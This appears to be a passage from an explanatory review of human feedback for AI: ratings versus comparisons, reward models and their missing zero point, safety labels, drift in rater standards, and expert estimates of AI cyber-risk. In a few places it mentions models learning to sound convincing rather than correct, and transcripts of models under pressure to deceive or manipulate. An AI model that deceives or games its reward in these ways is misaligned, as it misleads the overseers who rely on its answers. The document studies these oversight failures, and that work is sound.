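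It is less clear whether the annotators agreed with one another more when comparing answers than when rating them. Their raw preferences had a weighted kappa of only 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised the figure to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. The researchers compare 0.878 with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings, but the higher figure leaves out the pairs that were hardest to separate. The fairer comparison is probably 0.843 with 0.791, which is a modest advantage even after outliers were removed.

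The design also makes ratings look more like comparisons than they otherwise might, because annotators saw both responses while rating. Someone who gives one response a 4 and then notices that the other is better can give the better one a 5.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had thirteen people rate 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compare the same responses in 500 pairs, with the option of calling the two responses equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each item and checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison. The results from ratings and comparisons differed for 59% of pairs.

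That sounds like a collapse of agreement, but most of the mismatches involve ties.

| Result for a pair of responses | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same response preferred by both methods | 27.3% |
| Equal by both methods | 13.3% |
| Equal by one method only | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

When both methods produced a winner, the winners matched about two-thirds of the time. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did (40.8% of pairs against 30.9%), which again suggests that people detect smaller differences when comparing.

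Much of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between people. One person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point where only one side said "equal". By the same rule, the ratings and the comparisons agreed 63% of the time. Combined judgments should be steadier than one person's, so the difference between rating and comparing may still have had some effect. Neither figure is impressive, since random answers with the same proportions of wins and ties would score about 56% in the second case.

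Bansal and colleagues believe that people look for different things when comparing responses than when rating them. In one of their examples, people comparing two responses preferred the dense one because the other seemed dull, while those giving ratings marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions. The researchers also had people rate two responses shown together, each from 1 to 7. For 58% of pairs, these ratings implied a different verdict from the separate ratings. If that isn't just noise, seeing a second response changes the judgment even when people still answer with a number. The mock jurors' ratings shifted similarly once they could see other cases.

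Neither study can show which method was more accurate, because nobody knows which response was better. An ideal test would ask the same people to rate answers singly and to choose between pairs of them, combining the two studies' designs with the answer key that Steyvers and his co-authors had.

### Grading how harmful an output is

Overseers who check for harm often rate its severity on a scale. Two of them may give different scores because they see different amounts of harm or because they use the scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) tries to separate these two causes. Some raters use only the ends of the scale and others cluster their scores around a few values, so the study checks whether a rater's higher scores go with a greater chance that the true severity exceeds any given level, and whether the scores distinguish outputs whose severity differs.

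A rater who marks every output two points too high can still pass the ordering test. The study doesn't define a good rater as one who scores true severity correctly, because nobody can observe that directly. Researchers can therefore check the order and consistency of safety ratings much more easily than whether the ratings are too high or too low overall.

People can nevertheless agree on absolute ratings when the scale is explicit. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, had people grade transcripts in which AI models faced pressure to deceive, manipulate or otherwise misbehave. A 5 meant the model handled the situation perfectly, a 3 meant its behaviour was mixed, and a 1 meant it did exactly the wrong thing the scenario tested for. Graders also had a list of good and bad behaviours to look for in each scenario.

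Five people graded each of 50 transcripts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 86% of pairs of grades were within one point of each other. They agreed much more than the mental-health experts discussed earlier. An AI judge's scores typically differed from the human averages by only about half a point, so the AI and the people agreed on level as well as order.

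The written descriptions probably helped by giving everyone the same idea of what a 3 or a 5 meant, which the jurors naming dollar amounts lacked. But the AI judge had rated 20 of the transcripts as clear passes or failures, and people agree more easily on those. The standard deviation of people's grades was 0.33 for failures and 1.01 for borderline cases. Decisions about what to release or block often depend on borderline cases, where a shared scale helped least.

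The people and the AI judge also had different reasons for their grades. When they marked which bad behaviours had occurred, their choices overlapped very little (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match). An overseer who relied on the shared grade could therefore be right that a transcript was a failure but wrong about what to fix. The five-point grades also measure conduct rather than the probability of harm, so agreement on them is little evidence of how well the same people could estimate a risk.

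### Close pairs

Comparison works best when the difference between outputs is plain. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) studied cases where the difference is less clear. They had two AI models each summarize a news article or a conversation five times, paired each summary from one model with one from the other, and asked people which they preferred in each pair. Across 100 news articles, people preferred the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time.

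The researchers predict such trouble with a measure they call separability. It compares how similar a model's summaries are to one another with how similar they are to the other model's summaries:

separability = larger of the two within-model similarities − similarity between the models.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, one model's summaries have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other, the other model's have 0.7, and summaries from different models have 0.75. The separability is then only 0.05, and a reader would struggle to tell which model wrote what. Most sets of five judgments contained preferences for both models when separability was 0.2 or lower, but fewer than half did when it was about 0.4. AI raters were also more consistent when the summaries were easier to tell apart.

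Some of this inconsistency may have been good judgment. The five pairs contained different summaries, so a reader who preferred the first model's summary in one pair and the second model's in another could have been right both times. The study shows that a single pair is a poor basis for deciding which model is better, but not that people contradict themselves about the same two texts. Bansal and colleagues offer some evidence on that point. In their data, pairs whose ratings and comparisons clashed had smaller gaps in their ratings, and people disagreed more often about which response was better.

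Comparing AI answers gets harder as AI systems improve, because the answers are more often close in quality. An overseer needs almost no training to pick a fluent, sensible answer over a garbled one. But when both answers are fluent and one contains a subtle error, picking the better one may take as much expertise as writing a correct answer.

### Persuasive answers

People who can't judge an answer's substance may judge its presentation instead. In experiments by Steyvers and his co-authors, participants trusted longer explanations more, although length did not predict accuracy. The researchers suspect that if people choose longer and more confident explanations, training on those choices could teach a model to sound convincing whether or not it is right.

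People do not always favor longer answers. In the comparisons that Bansal and his co-authors collected, the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. However, the researchers had capped response length, which limited any advantage a longer answer could gain. Their raters also chose which response was better overall, whereas the participants judging trivia and exam questions had to say whether an answer was correct.

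The order of responses may also affect which one people prefer. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response people read last may leave a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have generated more of the second responses. The ratings favoured the second response by about the same amount, so if order did bias annotators, rating each response did not remove the bias.

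### What a comparison cancels out

Despite these problems, there is a good reason to expect comparison to remove one kind of error. A simple model of an overseer's grade is

grade = h + s × quality + noise,

where h is how generous the overseer is and s is how widely the overseer spreads grades. Another overseer will have a different h and s, and nothing in the grades alone shows whether a 4 means a good output or a kind marker. If one overseer compares outputs A and B, the difference between the two grades is

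s × (quality of A − quality of B) + noise.

The overseer's generosity has dropped out, and s doesn't affect which output should win as long as it is positive. Each output serves as the reference point for the other, much as a known sound did for the listeners in Stevens's experiments.

Comparing outputs doesn't remove the noise in people's judgments, so their choices between outputs of similar quality are unreliable. Overseers can also have different ideas of quality, not just different scales. If one cares mainly about accuracy and another about tone, they may choose different outputs however carefully they compare them.

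Comparing two outputs cancels out an overseer's generosity, but it also cancels out anything the outputs have in common. Suppose two chatbot answers about mixing medicines both give a dangerous dose, but one is better organized. The shared error lowers the quality of both equally, so the better-organized answer still wins, and the record of that choice looks the same as one between two safe answers. Even if both answers in every pair were dangerous, every comparison would still produce a winner. Adding more overseers would make the ranking more reliable but wouldn't reveal the danger.

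Absolute grading would let an overseer who noticed the wrong dose fail both answers, but it would not help one who missed it. The participants judging multiple-choice answers were often in the second position, since most had no special knowledge of the subjects and went along with the model's choice in 82% of cases. A mistake in only one answer can do more harm, because an overseer who misses it may prefer the dangerous answer for being longer or sounding surer, and then even the ranking is wrong. A disagreement between two answers may prompt the overseer to check the dose, but there is no such prompt when both contain the same error.

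Some datasets let annotators reject both answers. HelpSteer2-Preference included the option "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The researchers excluded these judgments from the preference scores, because rejecting both answers doesn't show which is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later and broader dataset, drops every pair that even one annotator rejected this way. This keeps meaningless choices out of the training data, but also discards the only judgments in which annotators directly said an answer was unacceptable, not merely worse than another.

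## Reward models trained on comparisons

Nobody can read and judge every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict people's judgments. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers use the number to adjust the chatbot, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick the best of several answers. Most reward models learn the number from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Those choices don't show whether either answer was acceptable, so the number doesn't show whether an answer is acceptable, even though it looks like a grade.

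### From choices to scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of answers A and B to a prompt x, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ turns any gap into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

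Each record in the training data contains a prompt, the answer a rater chose and the answer the rater turned down. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Each comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the loss is smallest when the model scores A about 1 point higher than B.

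Now add a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, using a different constant for each prompt if you like. The gap becomes

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The constant c(x) cancels because both formulas use the scores only through this gap, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. No amount of comparison data can favour one c(x) over another. Theorists get round this by choosing a zero themselves. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) requires the scores for each prompt to add up to zero. This fixes the constant but doesn't measure quality, since the scores for a set of terrible answers can also add up to zero.

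Suppose one user asks for a birthday message and gets two harmless answers. Another asks how to combine two medicines, and both answers give a dangerous dose.

| Prompt | Score of better answer | Score of worse answer | Chance the better one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday message | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Medicines | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Medicines, with 10 subtracted from both scores | −8 | −9 | 0.73 |

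The last two rows fit the raters' choices equally well. A developer who saw the second row would have no reason to think the medical answers were worse than the birthday messages.

### Obvious faults and hidden ones

The gap itself is also easy to misread. Turning the first formula round gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of raters who prefer A. The gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer one answer, which need not match how much worse the other one is.

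Suppose 95% of raters prefer a tidy answer to one that is identical except for a formatting error. The reward gap between the two is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. Now suppose raters compare a correct answer with a fluent one that recommends a fatal dose. If a fifth of raters notice the dose and the rest choose at random, 60% will prefer the correct answer, and the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4. The formatting error therefore lowers the reward about seven times as much as the fatal dose does.

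Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds a theory around this problem. Raters may split evenly because two answers are close in value, or because the difference between them is large but hidden. In Xing's model,

log odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format, and attention is low when a difference takes effort to spot. Even if the default is zero, raters' choices show only the product of attention and the difference in value. Adding more raters of the same kind would measure that product more precisely but would not separate attention from the difference in value. Low attention also makes it slower to learn which answer is better, since the minimum number of choices needed rises about a hundredfold when attention falls to a tenth.

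Uneven attention can even put the scores in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is the best of three answers and C is the worst. Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B and 88% prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C, because A's advantage over C is hard to see. The majority is right about each pair, but no three Bradley–Terry scores can fit these percentages, because if A scores higher than B, A should also beat C more often than B does. The model's best fit is a compromise that ranks B first.

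Xing found a small inconsistency of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Across 15,001 votes on 32 models, the results departed from any single set of scores by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The departure weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The data also combine votes from many raters on many prompts, which could produce the same pattern even if no rater's attention lapsed.

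How long people take to choose may supply some of the missing information. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer. But people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms could record these times, although judging a bar's angle is much simpler than judging medical advice.

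Developers can also ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had raters judge some pairs of answers twice. They favoured the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Stronger preferences were more consistent, at least in this small sample of 75 comparisons. But raters can't factor a danger they haven't noticed, such as a fatal dose, into how strongly they prefer an answer.

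*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that some methods meant to use preference strength estimate it with a reward model trained on plain choices, so they carry over the confusion. It proposes asking people how much they would pay instead. But if raters are like the mock jurors who named dollar awards, each will use a different dollar scale, and their amounts will be hard to combine.

### Picking the least bad answer

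In best-of-N selection, a chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If all N answers to the question about medicines give a dangerous dose, the user gets the best written of these dangerous answers. Generating more answers helps only if at least one of them is acceptable. If each answer has a 1% chance of being acceptable, there is a 72% chance that all 32 answers in a batch of 32 are bad.

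The choices that trained the reward model would fit just as well if every score for a given prompt were 10 points lower. If a system returns nothing unless the top score passes a cutoff, that cutoff therefore has no fixed meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises developers to recalibrate reward scores before using them as a safety gate.

The same problem affects anyone who compares scores across prompts, for example to pick the best tenth of a large dataset for further training. In practice, the scores are less arbitrary than the proof allows. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts. People had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and six published reward models each picked the top 30% of the pool. The models' selections had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73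 for the best possible one.

They then estimated each prompt's typical score from a separate set of answers and subtracted it. This left the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The constants that don't affect the Bradley–Terry loss therefore contained useful information, even in the three models trained on pairwise preferences. A likely reason is that the same network scores the answers to every prompt. If it learns from one set of comparisons that vague answers lose, it will probably give low scores to another prompt's answers when they are all vague.

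However, the loss does not require the model to keep this information. In a further experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models without the term ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better, getting 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%. But the answers they selected from the whole pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower. Standard tests of reward models measure accuracy on pairs, so a developer who relied on that measure would have picked the model that was worse at selecting from the whole pool.

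Raw cutoffs also transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in a related dataset. Some of that increase may reflect real differences between the answers, because those in the related dataset came from different sources. Cutoffs designed to limit the share of unhelpful answers did better, keeping that share within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models.

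### Where the missing zero does no harm

The missing zero hardly matters for the main use of reward models, which is training chatbots with RLHF. RLHF looks for the chatbot that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for straying too far from the chatbot it started with. Adding c(x) to the reward for every answer to a prompt changes the average by the same amount whatever the chatbot answers, so the same chatbot is still the best. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model, also uses only differences between answers to the same prompt.

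Some developers deliberately discard the zero point of the reward scale. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method for training AI agents that write software. The method groups attempts at a task by their outcome, fits Bradley–Terry scores within each group and repeatedly re-centres them, because the later steps use only relative values. The outcome measures how well an attempt went in absolute terms, and the comparisons add finer distinctions among attempts with the same outcome.

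The confusion between consistency and severity does carry over into training. In the best chatbot by the RLHF standard, a score gap changes the odds of one answer relative to another by a factor of

e^(gap / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for straying. With β at 1, training makes the answer with the formatting error 19 times rarer relative to its tidy twin. It makes the fatal dose only 1.5 times rarer relative to the correct one.

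### Letting raters reject every answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, restore a zero point to the reward scale by letting raters reject all the answers instead of picking one. Economists who study consumer choice call this taking the outside option. Such judgments were discarded from some earlier datasets, but Rho and Lee train on them.

Their model gives each answer a value to the rater, and gives rejection a value too. The rater sees each value with some random error added and picks the highest. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard assumption in such models, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to its value. Only differences matter here too, so one can subtract the value of rejection from everything. Rejection then scores exactly 0, and since e⁰ = 1,

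P(choose answer i) = e^R(i) / (1 + Σ e^R(j)),

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σ e^R(j)),

where R(i) is the new score of answer i and the sums cover all the answers on offer. Dividing the first formula by the second and taking logarithms gives

R(i) = ln(P(choose answer i) / P(reject all)).

Adding a constant to every answer's score now changes the predictions, because the 1 in the denominator stays the same. For example, the birthday messages might score 2 and 1, and the medical answers −2 and −3.

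| Prompt | Choose better answer | Choose worse answer | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday message | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Medicines | 11% | 4% | 84% |

For both prompts, 73% of the raters who pick an answer pick the better one. The prompts differ in the share of raters who reject both answers.

A score of 0 means that a rater offered only that answer would accept it half the time. A positive score therefore means that raters would accept the answer more often than not, but it doesn't give the probability of harm. The zero point also depends on the prompt, since people forgive more in a poem than in medical advice. If a poem and a piece of medical advice both score 1, they exceed their own standards by the same margin, but they aren't necessarily equally good. Raters who overlook a fatal dose in medical advice will also accept the answer.

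Rebalancing the data can also easily distort the zero point, and Rho and Lee warn developers against it when raters reject very few or very many answers. Suppose raters reject everything in 10% of cases and a developer duplicates those records until they make up half the data. Every score then drops by about 2.2, so an answer that nine in ten raters would accept appears to have only an even chance of being accepted.

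### A cutoff for best-of-N

A meaningful zero doesn't make best-of-N safe by itself. The reward model makes mistakes, and picking the highest of many scores favours answers that it has overrated. On prompts where good answers are rare, generating more answers gives a bad one more chances to score above zero. Rho and Lee therefore raise the cutoff as the number of answers grows, with a procedure they call best of mini-N in-loop:

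1. The chatbot writes a small batch of answers.
2. The reward model finds the highest-scoring answer so far.
3. If its score beats the cutoff for the number of answers written so far, the system returns it and stops.
4. Otherwise the chatbot writes another batch, until it has used up its budget.
5. If no answer has passed, the system returns the best one anyway or declines to answer, and a company could then hand the question to a person.

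To set the cutoffs, they first look for hard prompts, for which the reward model gives very few answers a score above zero. They then collect the scores of all the answers to those prompts. Let F(s) be the share of these scores that are at or below s. The chance that N answers all score at or below s is F(s) multiplied by itself N times, and the cutoff for N answers is the s that solves

F(s)^N = F(0).

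Raising the cutoff as the number of answers grows can keep the chance that at least one passes as low as it would be for a single answer. If 95% of answers to hard prompts score below zero, one answer has a 5% chance of passing a cutoff of zero. With 16 answers, the chance that at least one passes is 56%. Raising the cutoff to about the 99.7th percentile of the scores brings it back to 5%.

Rho and Lee tested the method on a task where a small language model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. With an ordinary best-of-N rule and a cutoff of zero, the system accepted 104 bad reviews when it had one answer to choose from and 210 when it had 32, even though the average quality of the selected reviews improved. The table shows the results with a budget of 32 answers.

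| Method | Bad reviews accepted | Good reviews accepted | Good reviews rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cutoff of zero | 210 | 1,539 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, rising cutoff | 63 | 1,053 | 548 |
| Two batches of 16, cutoff of zero | 225 | 1,510 | 73 |

The rising cutoff accepted 70% fewer bad reviews, partly because it accepted far fewer reviews of any kind, and most of those it rejected were good. Among the reviews it accepted, the share of bad ones fell from 12% to 6%. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for film reviews. Keeping the cutoff at zero and stopping early instead reduced the average time from 7.98 seconds to 6.16.

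This test used simulated raters instead of people. An existing sentiment model supplied the true quality of each review, and the researchers added Gumbel noise to it to simulate the raters' judgments, with rejection fixed at 0. The raters therefore behaved exactly as the theory assumes, and their standard never changed. The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but gives no evidence that they hold for people.

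*CoArena* (2026), which compares AI agents, also records "both unacceptable" as a separate label, but it counts the label as a tie when calculating ratings, so two dreadful agents can get the same scores as two excellent ones. Even ordinary ties may be weak evidence about the competitors. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties were more common on very easy and highly objective questions, and that ignoring them made predictions of later results 1% to 3% more accurate.

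*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes declining to answer among the candidate responses. When the supplied legal documents don't contain the answer to a question, its rules rank declining above any attempt. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn that every attempt is worse than declining in these cases, without needing a zero point on its reward scale. But someone has to know which questions the documents can answer, which is easier to arrange in a constructed dataset than in real use.

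### Separate labels for safe and unsafe

Two years before Rho and Lee, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had fixed a zero for harm in much the same way. Their raters labelled each answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harm comparisons and the safety labels together trained a cost model, whose score C rises with harm. Its loss is

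−average of ln σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − average of [ln σ(s₁C₁) + ln σ(s₂C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two answers, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second rewards the model for putting unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. Dai and colleagues show that this is equivalent to comparing every answer with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border of safety and has a cost of 0. Adding a constant to all the costs would move the real answers but not the imaginary one, so the loss would change.

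Training then maximizes helpfulness while keeping the cost down. The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee and limited the average cost instead. The average can meet the limit even when one answer is very harmful. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 6 average −0.3. Developers can require a lower average as a safety margin, and *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which uses the same cost loss, lets them set the limit to any value. Neither change guarantees that each answer is safe.

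After three rounds of training, the share of answers that raters flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' test prompts. Raters also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

The cost model was better at absolute judgments than relative ones. The version trained on all three rounds correctly labelled 85.8% of answers as safe or unsafe but ranked only 70.4% of pairs correctly. This is probably partly because many pairs contained two safe answers or two unsafe ones, which are harder to rank than a safe answer and an unsafe one.

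*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to training one model on both comparisons and safety labels. When raters compare two harmless answers, training on that comparison raises the cost score of the less safe one, possibly above zero, the threshold for unsafe. The paper gives two examples of safe answers that the older cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70. It also argues that comparisons outweigh labels in training, since six answers to a prompt yield 15 comparisons but only six labels.

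The formula counts both answers' labels again in every comparison, which weakens the objection about numbers. The two kinds of judgment don't have to conflict either, since costs of −3 and −5 satisfy both. But the two examples suggest that the model doesn't always assign such costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the cost model with a plain classifier that outputs 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. Dai and colleagues had already tried using a safety classifier's output in this role and found it much less effective at making the chatbot harmless. They argue that the comparisons set the direction of training and the labels determine when it eases off.

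### Labels for good and bad

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use comparisons. Raters mark individual answers as desirable or undesirable. If two answers to a prompt are both bad, raters mark both as undesirable, whereas a comparison would record one as preferred.

The method borrows from prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. As *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) sets it out, training tries to maximize

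λ₁ σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable answer and λ₂ σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable one.

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, β controls how sharply the value changes with r, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two kinds of label. Training thus makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

The reference point z estimates how far the chatbot as a whole has moved from where it started, not where raters draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The raters' standard enters only through the labels, and KTO doesn't produce a score whose zero means "just acceptable". *SLIME* (2026) notes that developers can adjust the two weights when one label is much rarer than the other, and that KTO has matched or beaten methods that need pairs. Adjusting the weights would shift the zero in Rho and Lee's model, a problem KTO avoids because it has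 no such zero. But without that zero, KTO gives a best-of-N system no threshold for returning nothing.

Later versions often take their labels from checkable results rather than opinion. *Step-KTO* (2025) trains models to solve mathematics problems and labels a solution desirable when its final answer matches the known one. It also labels individual steps. *Function-Level Execution Feedback* applies the idea to code, using feedback from running it.

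Absolute judgments can help even when the training method needs pairs. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to score answers from 0 to 9, then trained a chatbot on pairs built from those scores. The chatbot averaged 43.5 across several benchmarks when the judge scored answers one at a time, compared with 41.5 when the judge scored two together. Pairs worked best when their scores differed by 2 or 3 points, and high-scoring pairs worked better than low-scoring ones. Since the judge was an AI model, these results may not hold for human raters.

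### A standard that moves

Every repair that relies on human labels assumes that people's standard for "acceptable" stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. They analysed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.1% of the time, and for the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

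The ranking was much steadier. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place. It had fallen during the first months of the study, but few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of models.

Voters active for at least a month became harsher over time, with their "both are bad" votes rising by 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues think people's expectations rose as better models appeared. The average model on the site in August 2024 would have been expected to beat the average model of May 2023 in 78% of contests, yet visitors rejected both answers about as often as before (20.6% of the time, compared with 19.4%).

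People may have been asking harder questions, which the researchers could not check directly because they had no access to the text of the prompts. But controlling for language, topic and difficulty barely changed the trend, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts.

"Both are bad" is an outside option, so these votes show what would happen to Rho and Lee's zero. If ties count as acceptances, a rise in rejections from 15.5% to 23.3% lowers every score by about 0.5. The later votes on those 14 pairs came about five months after the earlier ones on average. In that time, the same answer would have dropped from 0.3 to −0.2, or from acceptable to unacceptable. A reward model trained on votes from the whole period would learn a zero between the earlier and later ones.

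The same drift can affect KTO, because raters might have marked an answer good in 2023 but bad in 2024. Versions that get their labels by checking against known answers or running code avoid it. The labels in *Safe RLHF* are probably steadier than a general verdict of "bad", since raters had 14 written categories to check, but Dai and colleagues don't report whether raters applied them the same way in each round. Harmful answers fell from 53% to 2%. Growing strictness could not explain this, because stricter raters would have flagged more answers. Raters who grew used to harmful material might have flagged fewer, but hardly enough to explain so large a fall.

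Annotators' instructions also affect where a reward model puts its zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* told its annotators to reject both answers only for egregious faults, and to state a preference if both had followed the prompt without a critical error. Visitors to Chatbot Arena could press "both are bad" for any reason. Reward models trained on the two datasets would put zero in different places, and neither would be wrong.

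Chen and colleagues propose keeping some models frozen and having people judge them alongside new ones. Any change in the verdicts on the frozen models then measures the change in the raters, and developers can subtract it. When the researchers estimated the drift for each model from votes on the other models and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

This keeps the scale constant, but someone must decide which standard to use. No one can tell from the votes whether people came to expect more or learned to spot faults they had missed. If they had learned to notice wrong doses, their later verdicts would be better, and adjusting them to the 2023 standard would make dangerous answers look acceptable again.

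## Expert panels that put numbers on AI risk

Visitors to Chatbot Arena had two answers to compare, but an expert asked how much harm AI will do over the next five years has nothing similar to read, because most of that harm hasn't happened. Two recent projects have collected such estimates anyway. SaferAI, a French non-profit, splits a risk into small parts, asks experts about each one and uses a computer to combine their estimates. A team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 whole risks.

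### Splitting a risk into pieces

In December 2025 SaferAI published its general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind,

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

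An attack has several steps and fails if any of them fails. The method therefore estimates each step's chance of success, assuming the previous step succeeded, and multiplies these chances to get the attack's overall chance of success.

The researchers first use crime statistics, past cases and expert review to estimate each piece, assuming AI gives attackers no real help. Experts then estimate how AI would change each piece. The figures below are invented.

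| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 12 | 1.2 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 times |
| Expected yearly harm | $50 million | $173 million | 3.5 times |

No single change is large, but together they more than triple the harm.

"With AI" is too vague to estimate, so the researchers link each piece to a capability indicator, a test result that stands for what an AI system can do. They used two sets of 40 security tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, ranked the tasks by difficulty, and picked five from each set, ranging from easy to hard. For each chosen task, experts imagine an AI system that solves it and all easier ones more than nine times in ten but mostly fails at harder ones. They then estimate the piece for attackers with full access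 to that system. When a new AI system comes out, its test results show which existing estimates apply, without another round of expert estimates.

The link is loose in places. Some attacks depend on deceiving people, which neither test measures.

### Four questions for every estimate

SaferAI collects the estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question and gives an estimate alone. The experts then discuss their estimates and reasons as a group, each gives a second estimate in private, and the researchers combine the results. The experts don't have to agree, unlike the mock jurors whose discussions pushed awards up.

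For each number, experts following the protocol give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. They set the range before stating their confidence in it, to curb overconfidence. People who are told to give a range they are 90% sure of tend to make it too narrow. If two experts both answer 10% to 30%, but one is 50% confident and the other 90%, the researchers fit a wider spread of possible values to the less confident expert's answer.

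The protocol can lead experts to express more uncertainty, but it can't show whether they express enough. That would require checking whether their 80% confidence ranges contain the true value 80% of the time.

A computer then combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every piece from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible yearly harms.

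### How far the experts disagreed

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, the extortion of small companies, which had ten pieces and five capability levels, so each expert had 50 estimates to make in each of two rounds.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit. The dollar amounts that jurors named had no upper limit either.

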